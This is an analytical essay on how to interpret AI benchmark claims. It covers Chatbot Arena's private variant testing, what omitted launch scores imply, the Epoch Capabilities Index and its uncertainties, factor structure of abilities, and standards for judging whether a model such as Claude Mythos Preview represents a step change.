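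"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated the benefit of testing several variants and publishing only the best in two ways. In a simulation, a developer that tested 20 variants and kept the best gained about 50 points. This is a revised figure, and a summary box in the paper still gives about 100 points from ten variants. In an experiment on Chatbot Arena itself, the researchers entered one Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

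Arena, which runs the site, replied that luck adds only about 11 points even after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new users vote on new requests. It also pointed out that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap. *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical note on the original simulation, objects that Arena's critics simply chose how widely the scores would vary, that this choice produced the result, and that the simulation mixed luck in the votes with real differences between variants. Arena also considers it part of a benchmark's job to help a developer find its best variant.

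The number of votes behind each score explains much of the two sides' disagreement about luck, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. The identical copies had error margins of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if these are the usual 95% margins. Two copies of one model would then differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable, as the operators say. But a developer that always published the higher of two such scores would gain about 6 points on average, and one that published the best of 27 would gain about 22. The operators' figure of 11 points for the best of 50 implies a standard error of about 5, and at that level the best of 27 would gain about 10.

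The operators are also right that new votes reduce or remove the luck. Suppose a variant wins its private contest after 3,000 votes with 11 points of luck in its score. If the site pools old and new votes, about 5.5 points of luck remain after 3,000 new votes and about 1 point after 27,000. If it discards the old votes, none remains.

However, fresh votes do not remove a real advantage that is specific to the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and found that a mixture with 70% Arena data raised the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed requests and uses a language model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but the best of 27 variants at pleasing Arena's visitors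 still may not be the best at anything else.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's rules as of April 2026, still lets developers test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. Arena gives them the results privately, and they can withdraw a variant during testing. If they later release a model they tested this way, its score is preliminary until it has enough fresh votes, which removes most of the luck from the final score. But Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit the number of private variants, perhaps to three at a time. Because Arena does not publish the private results, outsiders still cannot find out whether a leading model was the only candidate or the best of 27.

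A lead of 10 or 20 points in a model's first days on the leaderboard therefore deserves little weight. A lead of that size after tens of thousands of new votes is probably real, though it reflects what Arena's visitors prefer.

### What a missing score implies

Readers can't see withdrawn variants, but they can notice a missing result in a launch table if they know which benchmarks to expect. Economic theory suggests treating such a gap as a sign of a poor result. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in a paper of the same year, argued that buyers should assume the worst about a seller who says nothing.

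The argument is known as unraveling. Suppose that the quality of sellers' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Sellers know their own quality, can prove it at no cost, and cannot lie. If they all stay silent, buyers will pay for the average quality, 50. Every seller above 50 can then get a better price by disclosing, so they do. The average quality of the silent sellers drops to 25, which gives everyone above 25 a reason to disclose, and so on. In the end only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing, and buyers correctly treat silence as a sign of the lowest quality.

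This reasoning implies that a reader should treat every missing benchmark score as a terrible one, but several of its assumptions can fail. Sellers in many markets do withhold information about quality, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats the reasons as one of its key theoretical questions.

Disclosure may be costly. If it costs 10 in the example above, sellers with quality below 20 do better by staying silent, and buyers should expect a quality of 10 from them rather than 0. For a large AI developer, running most benchmarks costs very little compared with training the model, so the cost of disclosure can explain only a few of the gaps.

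A seller may also not know the quality of its own product. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that low-quality sellers can then stay silent and be mistaken for uninformed ones. If half the sellers in the example don't know their own quality, and buyers cannot tell which, buyers should expect a silent seller's quality to be about 41. This seems important for AI models, because no developer runs all of the hundreds of benchmarks, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer has run a given one.

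Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that when a product has several attributes and customers differ in what they want, both good and bad producers may withhold information even when disclosing it is free. This is because more information can make customers quicker to switch between products, which pushes prices down. An AI model has far more attributes than most products, and a launch table has room for only some of them.

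Finally, unraveling requires buyers who draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where a sender could reveal or withhold private information and a receiver had to act on whatever the sender revealed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would act, and their predictions were closely related to how much they withheld.

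Players in the laboratory could learn from repeated rounds, but a reader of a launch post who overrates a model because of a missing score may never find out what the score was. If an independent tester does publish it, a newer model may already be out and the reader may no longer care. A developer that understands this would have little reason to publish the score itself.

The strength of the evidence from an omitted result depends on how much more likely the developer was to omit a poor score than a good one. Suppose that a developer has reported a coding test for its last five models and would leave it out 90% of the time after a poor score but only 10% of the time after a good one. The omission then multiplies the odds of a poor score by nine. If the developer has never reported the test for any model, the omission is about equally likely after either score and is almost no evidence about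 which one occurred. An omission is also weaker evidence when the developer gives a reason that outsiders can partly check. Anthropic dropped MMMU-Pro after finding many of the benchmark's images in its training data, so the omission is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is bad with pictures.

### How selective developers are in practice

Two studies allow a rough check on how selectively AI developers publish results and how much that matters. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked the official documents for four Chinese models as they stood on 10 May 2026: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1. They looked for scores on seven benchmarks that test how well a model uses information in very long texts, for a total of 28 possible entries. None appeared in the main results tables. Four appeared elsewhere,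 three of them for a small stand-in model that Zhipu had used to justify a design choice. The developers had filled 20 of 28 possible entries for seven benchmarks of coding and agents (models that carry out tasks with tools).

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models by putting a school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a long text. When the rest of the text consisted of other, unanswered maths problems, accuracy was 16 to 56 percentage points lower in the middle than at the end. When the other problems came with worked solutions, three of the four models showed almost no drop, even in the longest texts. Each figure comes from only 50 problems. The empty entries therefore coincided with a weakness, but the seven missing benchmarks would not necessarily have revealed it.

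The developers may not have been hiding it, since many customers buy these models for coding and may not care about the missing tests. The simple theory of unraveling also fits badly. DeepSeek's model had the smallest drop of the four in the two longer lengths of text with unanswered problems, so DeepSeek seems to have had something to gain from a comparison, yet it left the tests out of its main table like everyone else. Perhaps it did not know how its rivals would have done, or the developers all expected readers to look at the same few coding scores.

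If all the developers leave out results for the same area of ability, the omission has little effect on how a reader ranks their models. It mostly leaves the reader ignorant of that area, which matters if the reader then calls the models strong in general.

Omissions could also inflate estimates of overall capability, if developers report the benchmarks on which their models do unusually well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested for this with a statistical model that puts results from many benchmarks on one capability scale. They divided benchmarks created since 2024 into nine for which at least one of eight major developers had published a score and ten for which none had. They then estimated each AI model's capability separately from each group.

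The estimates were 0.12 units higher on average for the benchmarks that developers report. Ho and colleagues estimate that leading models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals two to three months of progress. To see whether chance could explain it, they repeatedly split the benchmarks at random and compared the two halves in the same way. The p-value, which is the share of random splits that produced a difference at least this large, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the benchmark they used to anchor the scale. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for the benchmarks they report or report scores strategically.

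This is only partly reassuring. The best estimate is still a small inflation, and with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a modest effect. The grouping is also crude, because a benchmark counted as reported if any developer had published even one score on it. The test therefore cannot detect a developer that reports a benchmark score for one model and omits it for the next after a bad result. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, paid for the work, and two of the five authors work there.

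The two studies are compatible. Developers clearly choose which kinds of ability to advertise, but this does not seem to inflate estimates based on many benchmarks by much. An outsider using a broad set of scores might allow for inflation equal to a few months of progress at most. There is no such estimate for a single striking score, which is subject to the full upward bias of picking the best of many tries.

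### Committing before the results are in

Psychology offers more direct evidence of what selection can do. Some of its journals now accept registered reports, which means they review a study's question and method and agree to publish it whatever the result. Anne Scheel and colleagues compared these with ordinary papers in 2021. According to Lee, 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with only 44% of 71 registered reports.

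Unpublished negative results alone probably cannot explain so large a drop. If 44% of all studies had positive results and all of those were published, only about 3% of negative results could be published for positive ones to make up 96% of the literature. Franco and colleagues found weaker selection in the social sciences. If a third of negative results were published, positive ones would make up about 70%. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses when publication is certain, which would lower the 44%. Researchers who need a positive result can also try several analyses and report the one that works, which is another case of picking the best of many tries.

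Selection can also affect what a result is compared with. Lee describes a review by Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Of these, 93% claimed to beat the standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak version of the standard method. An AI developer can likewise choose a weak comparison when it decides which rival models to include in a launch table, and at which settings.

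Arena's rules for models that are already public come close to a registered report. Once testing of such a model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena releases the score when testing is complete. The commitment is weaker if the developer has already tested the model privately, because it will then have a good idea of what the score will be. Outsiders can easily make a similar commitment. Before a launch, they can write down which benchmarks and rival models they consider most informative, and afterwards look for those first.

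## Estimating a model's level from a few benchmark scores

A few trustworthy scores for a new model are hard to combine into an estimate of its capability, because the tests differ greatly in difficulty and the older models worth comparing it with may have taken other tests. A simple average would favour whichever model took the easier ones. The research organisation Epoch AI tries to solve this problem with a composite index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index builds on a statistical method that Ho and colleagues developed to compare models that have not all taken the same tests.

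### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

The method gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. Its central formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped curve of item response theory. That theory normally deals with single questions, but here the score is a model's result on a whole benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A much weaker model should score close to 0%, and a much stronger one close to 100%.

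A benchmark's slope determines how quickly its scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model whose index value rises from 145 to 150 should go from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A gain of 10 percentage points on one test and 24 on another can therefore reflect the same improvement.

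Models that were tested on two benchmarks link those benchmarks to each other. In an invented example, all slopes are 2 and benchmark X has a difficulty of 1. Model A scores 80% on X, which implies a capability of 1.69, and 20% on benchmark Y, which implies that Y has a difficulty of 2.39. Model B was tested only on Y and scores 50%, so its capability is also 2.39. B is 0.69 units ahead of A, and the formula predicts that it would score 94% on X.

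Nobody knows any of these numbers in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them all together. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares program then adjusted the numbers to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

The scores alone don't determine where zero lies or how large a unit is. The predictions would stay the same if you added 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if you doubled every capability and difficulty and halved the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, an older test of everyday reasoning called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

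The dataset contained 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. It excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which used consistent set-ups, and others came from outside sources, whose set-ups often varied.

On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 (March 2023) is at 1.60 and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 2.65. The leading models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The method uses no information about release dates or computing power, so it does not assume this steady rise.

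The estimates also predict METR's time horizons fairly well, though these are not part of the benchmark data. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models for which METR had results. The line explained 85% of the variation among the rest, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data.

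A simpler formula applied to other benchmarks ranks models in a similar order. *Messier* (2026) leaves out the slopes and uses its own collection of tests for AI agents. Its ranking of 74 models has a correlation of 0.84 with the ECI's, where 1 would mean an identical order.

### Why scores near the ceiling mislead

Solving the formula for capability shows what a single score implies:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

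Here p is the score as a fraction. For a benchmark with α = 2 and D = 2, a score of 80% gives p / (1 − p) = 4. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing that by α gives 0.69, and adding D gives a capability of about 2.69. The next table shows the same calculation for other scores and for a gain of two percentage points from each.

| Score | Implied capability | Added by two more points | Equivalent progress at 0.55 units a year |
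|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.04 | 1 month |
| 80% | 2.69 | 0.07 | 1 to 2 months |
| 90% | 3.10 | 0.12 | 3 months |
| 95% | 3.47 | 0.27 | 6 months |
| 97% | 3.74 | 0.56 | 12 months |

On this curve, moving from 97% to 99% takes about a year of progress, even though the gain looks trivial in a launch table. Moving from 50% to 60% takes less than five months. The slope that Epoch AI gives for WeirdML implies a similar time for the move from 97% to 99%, which would take 14 points on the ECI, or about a year at the recent pace.

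A rise from 97% to 99% is weak evidence that a model is a year ahead, though, because the curve is so flat near the top that small errors in the score become large errors in estimated capability. On a test with 500 questions, the luck of which questions are included gives a score of 50% a standard error of about 2.2 points, compared with only 0.8 points for a score of 97%. But in units of capability, the standard error is 0.04 at 50% and 0.13 at 97%, equivalent to about one month and three months of progress.

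Faulty questions can cause larger errors. Suppose that 2% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, so that even a perfect model scores 98%. A model that scores 97% has answered 99% of the sound questions correctly. Correcting for the faults raises its estimated capability from 3.74 to about 4.29, a difference of a full year. For a model that scores 50%, the same correction changes the estimate by only 0.02, or about two weeks.

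The nearly tied GPQA Diamond scores in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra fall in this unhelpful range. On the illustrative curve, the small gap between the best and fifth-best scores corresponds to about five months of progress.

Scores near the bottom have the same problem. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet and most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. The first model to do well on such a benchmark may therefore initially get too much credit.

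Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. According to *Frontier Lag*, Epoch AI first rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options per question, for example, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%. An outsider can apply a similar rule without software by looking first at the benchmarks on which the new model and its rivals score in the middle of the range.

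### How much three or four scores can tell

Scores also scatter around the curve in the middle of the range, because models have particular strengths and testers use different set-ups. This scatter limits how precisely we can estimate a model's level from a few scores. Epoch AI estimates the scatter separately for each benchmark, starting from a guess of roughly 10 percentage points (one standard deviation) for an expected score of 50%. That guess seems reasonable, because Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fitted a similar curve to 4,605 scores and found scatter equivalent to about 11 points at an expected score of 50%.

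With a scatter of 10 points and a slope of 2, a single score near 50% gives a capability estimate with a standard error of 0.2 units. The 90% interval extends about seven months of progress in each direction. Three such scores reduce this to about four months, four scores to slightly less, and twelve to about two months. Four scores near 97% would give an interval roughly three times as wide as four near 50%.

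These intervals are too narrow for most launches. They assume that the difficulties and slopes are known exactly, which is least true of new benchmarks, and that the errors in the scores are independent. If a model is unusually good at programming and its developer reports four programming tests, all four scores will be too high as a guide to its general capability. A fifth programming test would not help much, but a test on an unrelated subject might.

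The scores also involve some luck. When a model has several results on the same benchmark, for instance at different effort settings, Epoch AI uses the highest. This makes sense for estimating what a model can do when it is well set up, but it slightly favours models with more results.

Developers' choices affect the data too. Of the scores Zhu took from Epoch AI's collection, 26% came from the model's developer, 34% from independent leaderboards and 23% from Epoch AI's own tests. Zhu could not trace the rest. Epoch AI accepts that developers may report their best results, and relies on the other sources to dilute the effect. This works least well in a model's first days, when the developer's scores may be the only ones.

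### Current values and their intervals

The published index differs slightly from the method in the 2025 paper. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version that produces a range of plausible values for each model, and it reports their average with a 90% credible interval. If the method's assumptions hold, this interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the scale. According to its *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks.

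On this scale, the paper's 0.55 units a year comes to about 13 points. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Its table for models released up to early August 2026 includes these values:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 143.8 | 140.5–157.8 |
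| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are within 1.4 points of each other, or about five weeks of progress. Each of their intervals covers roughly five months, so the index cannot rank them against each other, but it can place all four above Opus 4.6, whose interval does not overlap with theirs. The interval for Qwen3-Max is much wider. It covers 17 points, or more than a year of progress, and extends much further above the estimate than below it.

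Two models with overlapping intervals may still be distinguishable, however. The intervals describe positions relative to the two fixed models, and they tend to widen with distance from GPT-5. GPT-5.1, at 149.6, has an interval 2.3 points wide, compared with 6.4 for Fable 5. Much of the uncertainty about the newest models is probably about how far the whole group is above GPT-5, and an error in that distance would move all their scores up or down together. Comparing two of them properly requires an interval for the difference between their scores, which the table does not give.

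Some models have too few results to get a score on the general index. Epoch AI, for example, has enough results to place an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on a separate index for cyber skills, but not on the general one.

The order of the models is also more certain than the distances between them. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability*, an essay on measures of AI progress, argues instead that modelling assumptions determine the intervals, much as they do for IQ, where an increase from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as one from 85 to 100.

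Zhu's work on AI prices shows why this matters in practice. Zhu used ten benchmarks to link older and newer models, and tested nine of them for signs that test material had got into training data (contamination). On six, models from different periods scored differently even when their overall capability was the same. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking (its correlation with the original was 0.998). But under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error, dropping them roughly halved the part of the fall in AI prices attributed to rising capability.

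Jo and Wilson's experiments on theories of measurement also produced a fairly stable ranking and less stable gaps. An outsider can therefore be more confident that Fable 5 is ahead of Opus 4.6 than that it is 7.5 points ahead. This makes it harder to use the index to detect whether progress is accelerating, since that depends on the size of the gaps.

### Whether one number is enough

A single index would be of little use if models' abilities in different fields varied independently. We could then infer almost nothing about the other fields from a few good scores in one, and when a new model did something striking, we would have much more reason to think it had leapt ahead only in that field.

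A model's abilities do not seem to be independent. Epoch AI compared model rankings across 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Part of this correlation is unsurprising, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, taller children in a primary school know more words mostly because they are older, and the correlation would be much weaker within a single class.

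In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for further dimensions in benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation. The benchmarks that mattered most in it had positive and fairly similar weights, so he took it to represent general capability.

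The second component favoured models that were good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised this as a description of Claude, and Burnham called the component "Claudiness". The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The analysis alone is fairly weak evidence, because the component was only borderline significant against random data and Burnham had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models. But individual scores fit the pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicted, and that several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

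Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* has since measured the pattern more directly, using versions of the index for single fields. These keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimate a model's capability from its scores in one field. A model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with 160 overall. The method scales every field to the general pace of progress, so it cannot show whether AI is improving faster at software than at mathematics.

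Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that most generations of Claude, including recent ones, were stronger at software than their general value would suggest. They were weaker at mathematics, but that gap may be closing, since the mathematics values for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general values. A model can qualify for the analysis with only two benchmarks in each field, so a small gap for a single model means little, and the consistency across generations is better evidence.

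For judging a new model, Burnham's interpretation of the component matters more than the component itself. In what he calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer that raises it improves its model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a surprising success on one kind of task would be strong evidence of general improvement in the deep world and weak evidence in the contingent one.

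Burnham considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be a benchmark of something unusual that no developer has trained for. But outsiders do not know what the models were trained on, so they cannot tell what would be unusual for a model.

Three studies with larger or more complete sets of scores have tried to separate general ability from other causes of agreement between benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed results from a public leaderboard of open models and found that the dominant factor in the scores was largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and the abilities influence the scores. This model predicted results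 on benchmarks outside the original data more accurately than an approach that extracts abilities from the scores without separating out size.

A general factor found in data on models of very different sizes is weak evidence of how two models of similar size compare. General ability could still be real, since being larger may make a model better at nearly everything.

Developers rarely disclose the size of leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead in *One Capability or Many* (2026). Zhu analyzed scores, as of July 2026, for 96 model configurations (each a model at one effort setting) on 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks done with tools, and Zhu asked whether these "economic" benchmarks measure something the other eight don't.

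One factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation, and it closely followed release date. After Zhu removed the effect of date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, though the interval for this drop includes zero. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

Zhu's second test asked how well the other 11 benchmarks predict a model's score on an economic one. Their simple average explained 77% of the variation. A version with three factors explained 81%, a statistically significant improvement. The simple average did better when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, but these were less accurate overall. The three factors also helped to predict most of the other benchmarks. A single number seems to miss some real structure in the scores, but not much, and that structure does not divide neatly into academic and economic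 ability.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures of ability, using the answers of more than 4,000 leaderboard models to individual questions. One of the best combines a general ability with a separate ability for each benchmark. Given one correct and one incorrect held-back answer, it rated the correct one as more likely to be correct 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a single general ability. A more flexible structure fitted the original data slightly better but scored 77% on the held-back answers, which suggests that it had fitted noise. Many of the leaderboard models are modified copies of a few others, so these results may not carry over to leading commercial models.

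Other studies have found three or eight factors. Zhu notes that the number depends as much on the rule for deciding when a factor is real as on the data. The *ADELE technical blog* adds that such analyses need tests covering most of the relevant abilities, which is hard to guarantee for AI.

The number of factors may matter less than how much a single index leaves out, which is modest on Zhu's figures. A single index seems good enough to tell whether one model is about a year ahead of another. It is much less suitable for choosing between models released in the same month, when the effect of date disappears and differences in specialisation may be as large as differences in general capability. Four scores are too few to estimate three separate abilities, so it is sensible to estimate one, allow for a wider interval than the formula gives, and check the relevant field separately before making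 a claim about it.

### Getting more out of saturated benchmarks

When all the available scores are near the ceiling, how a model solved the tasks may still reveal something about its strength. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests this with transcripts, which are full records of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use.

The researchers simulated saturation with older results. They used models from one half-year as a reference group and tried to estimate the capability of models from the next half-year. A question counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly. The estimates used only transcripts of correct answers to saturated questions, so the new models' scores on those questions gave no information about their capability. They then compared each estimate with the model's measured ability on the remaining,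 harder questions. They did this for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity.

The best method had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which showed more capability. The researchers then converted these judgements into estimates using the reference models, whose abilities they knew. The average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that did not use transcripts. Scoring each transcript alone, or using features such as its length, did not do significantly better than the baseline overall.

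That factor somewhat overstates the method's advantage, partly because it compares squared errors. In the original units, errors fell by a factor of about 2.3. The baseline also assumed that every new model was only as good as the average model of the previous half-year. Anyone who follows AI would have guessed that new models were better, and the study does not report how much transcripts would improve on that guess.

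The results also varied by subject. Pairwise judging cut the squared error from 2.14 to 0.14 in programming and from 1.39 to 0.26 in cybersecurity. In mathematics and science, the improvements were smaller and not statistically significant, and over a longer history the method failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning, because companies hide it. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts made the squared error three to four times as large in programming, cybersecurity and science. In programming, the method still beat the baseline without the reasoning for all six closed models that the researchers tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider with public access to a new model could therefore run an old programming benchmark on it and learn something about its level from the solutions, even if they were all correct.

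The method did worst when a new kind of model appeared. In early 2025, judges calibrated on ordinary models assessed the first reasoning models on mathematics. They underestimated all five reasoning models by a wide margin, with a squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models. Hiding the long reasoning text only about halved the error. Transcripts may therefore be a reasonable guide to a model that resembles its predecessors, but they could miss the kind of advance that outsiders most want to detect.

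## How to measure whether an advance is a step change

A step change is an advance clearly larger than the previous trend predicts on a stated measure. People can choose different measures and trends, and they can disagree about how large the difference must be to count as "clearly" larger. In April 2026, some people who disagreed about Claude Mythos Preview accepted the same scores but applied different standards to them.

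### Six standards

| Standard | Question | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Months ahead of trend | How much earlier did this score arrive than the old pace predicted? | A steady earlier trend |
| Slope ratio | How much faster is progress after a chosen date than before it? | Several models on each side of the date |
| Discontinuity in years | How many years of earlier progress came in one step? | A long record |
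| Practical threshold | Can the model do something important that earlier models could not? | A threshold fixed in advance |
| Equal budget | Does the model beat its predecessor with the same tools, time and computing? | A control run |
| Persistence | Do later models keep the gain, or add to it? | Time |

The third standard comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. The group measures how far a new record exceeds the level predicted by the past trend, then divides the excess by the past rate of progress per year. This gives the size of the jump in years of earlier progress, and the group looked for jumps of at least ten years. Nuclear weapons were an extreme case, a jump of thousands of years in the energy explosives release per unit of weight.

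This test uses the same arithmetic as months ahead of trend but sets a much higher bar, one that suits technologies that improve slowly. GPT-4 came out less than four years ago, so to pass, an AI model would have to jump by more than all the progress since then. A model can fail this test and still surprise the people who work with it.

### Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic calculated a slope ratio using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It took the best configuration of each of its models, kept only those that set a new company record, and fitted one straight line before a chosen breakpoint and another after it. It did this with the breakpoint at each of the three previous models.

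With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28. The earlier pace is nearly the same in both cases, so almost all of the difference between the ratios comes from the later line. When that line starts at Opus 4.6, it covers only two months and contains one new model. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score two months later, the ratio would have been about 2.1.

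The lead over the old trend is less sensitive to such choices. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, fits a single line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it:

5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

One commentator estimated that the same release represented 8.6 months of progress, by multiplying the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by 4.28. But the old pace would have produced two months of progress anyway, so this method gives a lead of 6.6 months. He also read a jump of about 8 points off Anthropic's graph. At 15.7 points a year, that is about six months of progress, or a lead of four. The leads from the three methods therefore differ less than the headline figures do.

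The score itself is also uncertain. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and a later card gives Mythos Preview a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. The old trend line was at about 153 in April, so the interval corresponds to a lead of roughly three to nine months, even if we treat the line as exact. Most of the benchmarks are too easy to locate a model at this level precisely. Refitting on subsets of the same benchmarks also cannot show what score a different collection would have given, and Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. It seems fairly safe to say that Mythos Preview was above the company's trend, but there was very little evidence that progress had become four times as fast.

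### False alarms

Ho and colleagues tested how well a slope ratio detects a real change of pace. They simulated data in which benchmarks became harder at a steady rate while models improved steadily and then accelerated. Their method estimated the breakpoint from the resulting scores alone, and they counted an acceleration as detected when the slope ratio passed a set threshold.

With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all models accelerated. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half to four times the normal level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration mattered little, and the method detected an eightfold increase only slightly sooner than a doubling.

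The method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues tested it on generated data with a constant pace, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has recently doubled, and that the method would certainly detect a doubling. By Bayes' rule, an alarm raises that chance to only about 23%. The figure would be 44% with the lowest false-alarm rate and 17% with the highest. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for investigation by other means.

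Anthropic tried to guard against false alarms by refitting its index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time. This shows whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it comes out. The check is sensible, but the system card doesn't report how often earlier models appeared to break the trend.

On real data, Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in April 2024. The pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on their original scale, a ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2. METR's time horizons showed a similar change that year, when their doubling time fell from seven months to four, a ratio of 1.75.

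A lasting change of pace like this one moves models further and further above the old trend line, whereas a single jump leaves them a fixed distance above it. Each year at the faster pace adds another 0.337 units to the gap, which is more than eleven months of progress at the old rate.

### Whose trend, and why the jump

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public index and concluded that Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's trend but not the whole field's. By his account, earlier Claude models had consistently scored well below OpenAI's models, and Mythos Preview moved narrowly ahead of OpenAI's. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed that the analysis was meaningful. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports both views in *Claude Mythos #3* (2026).

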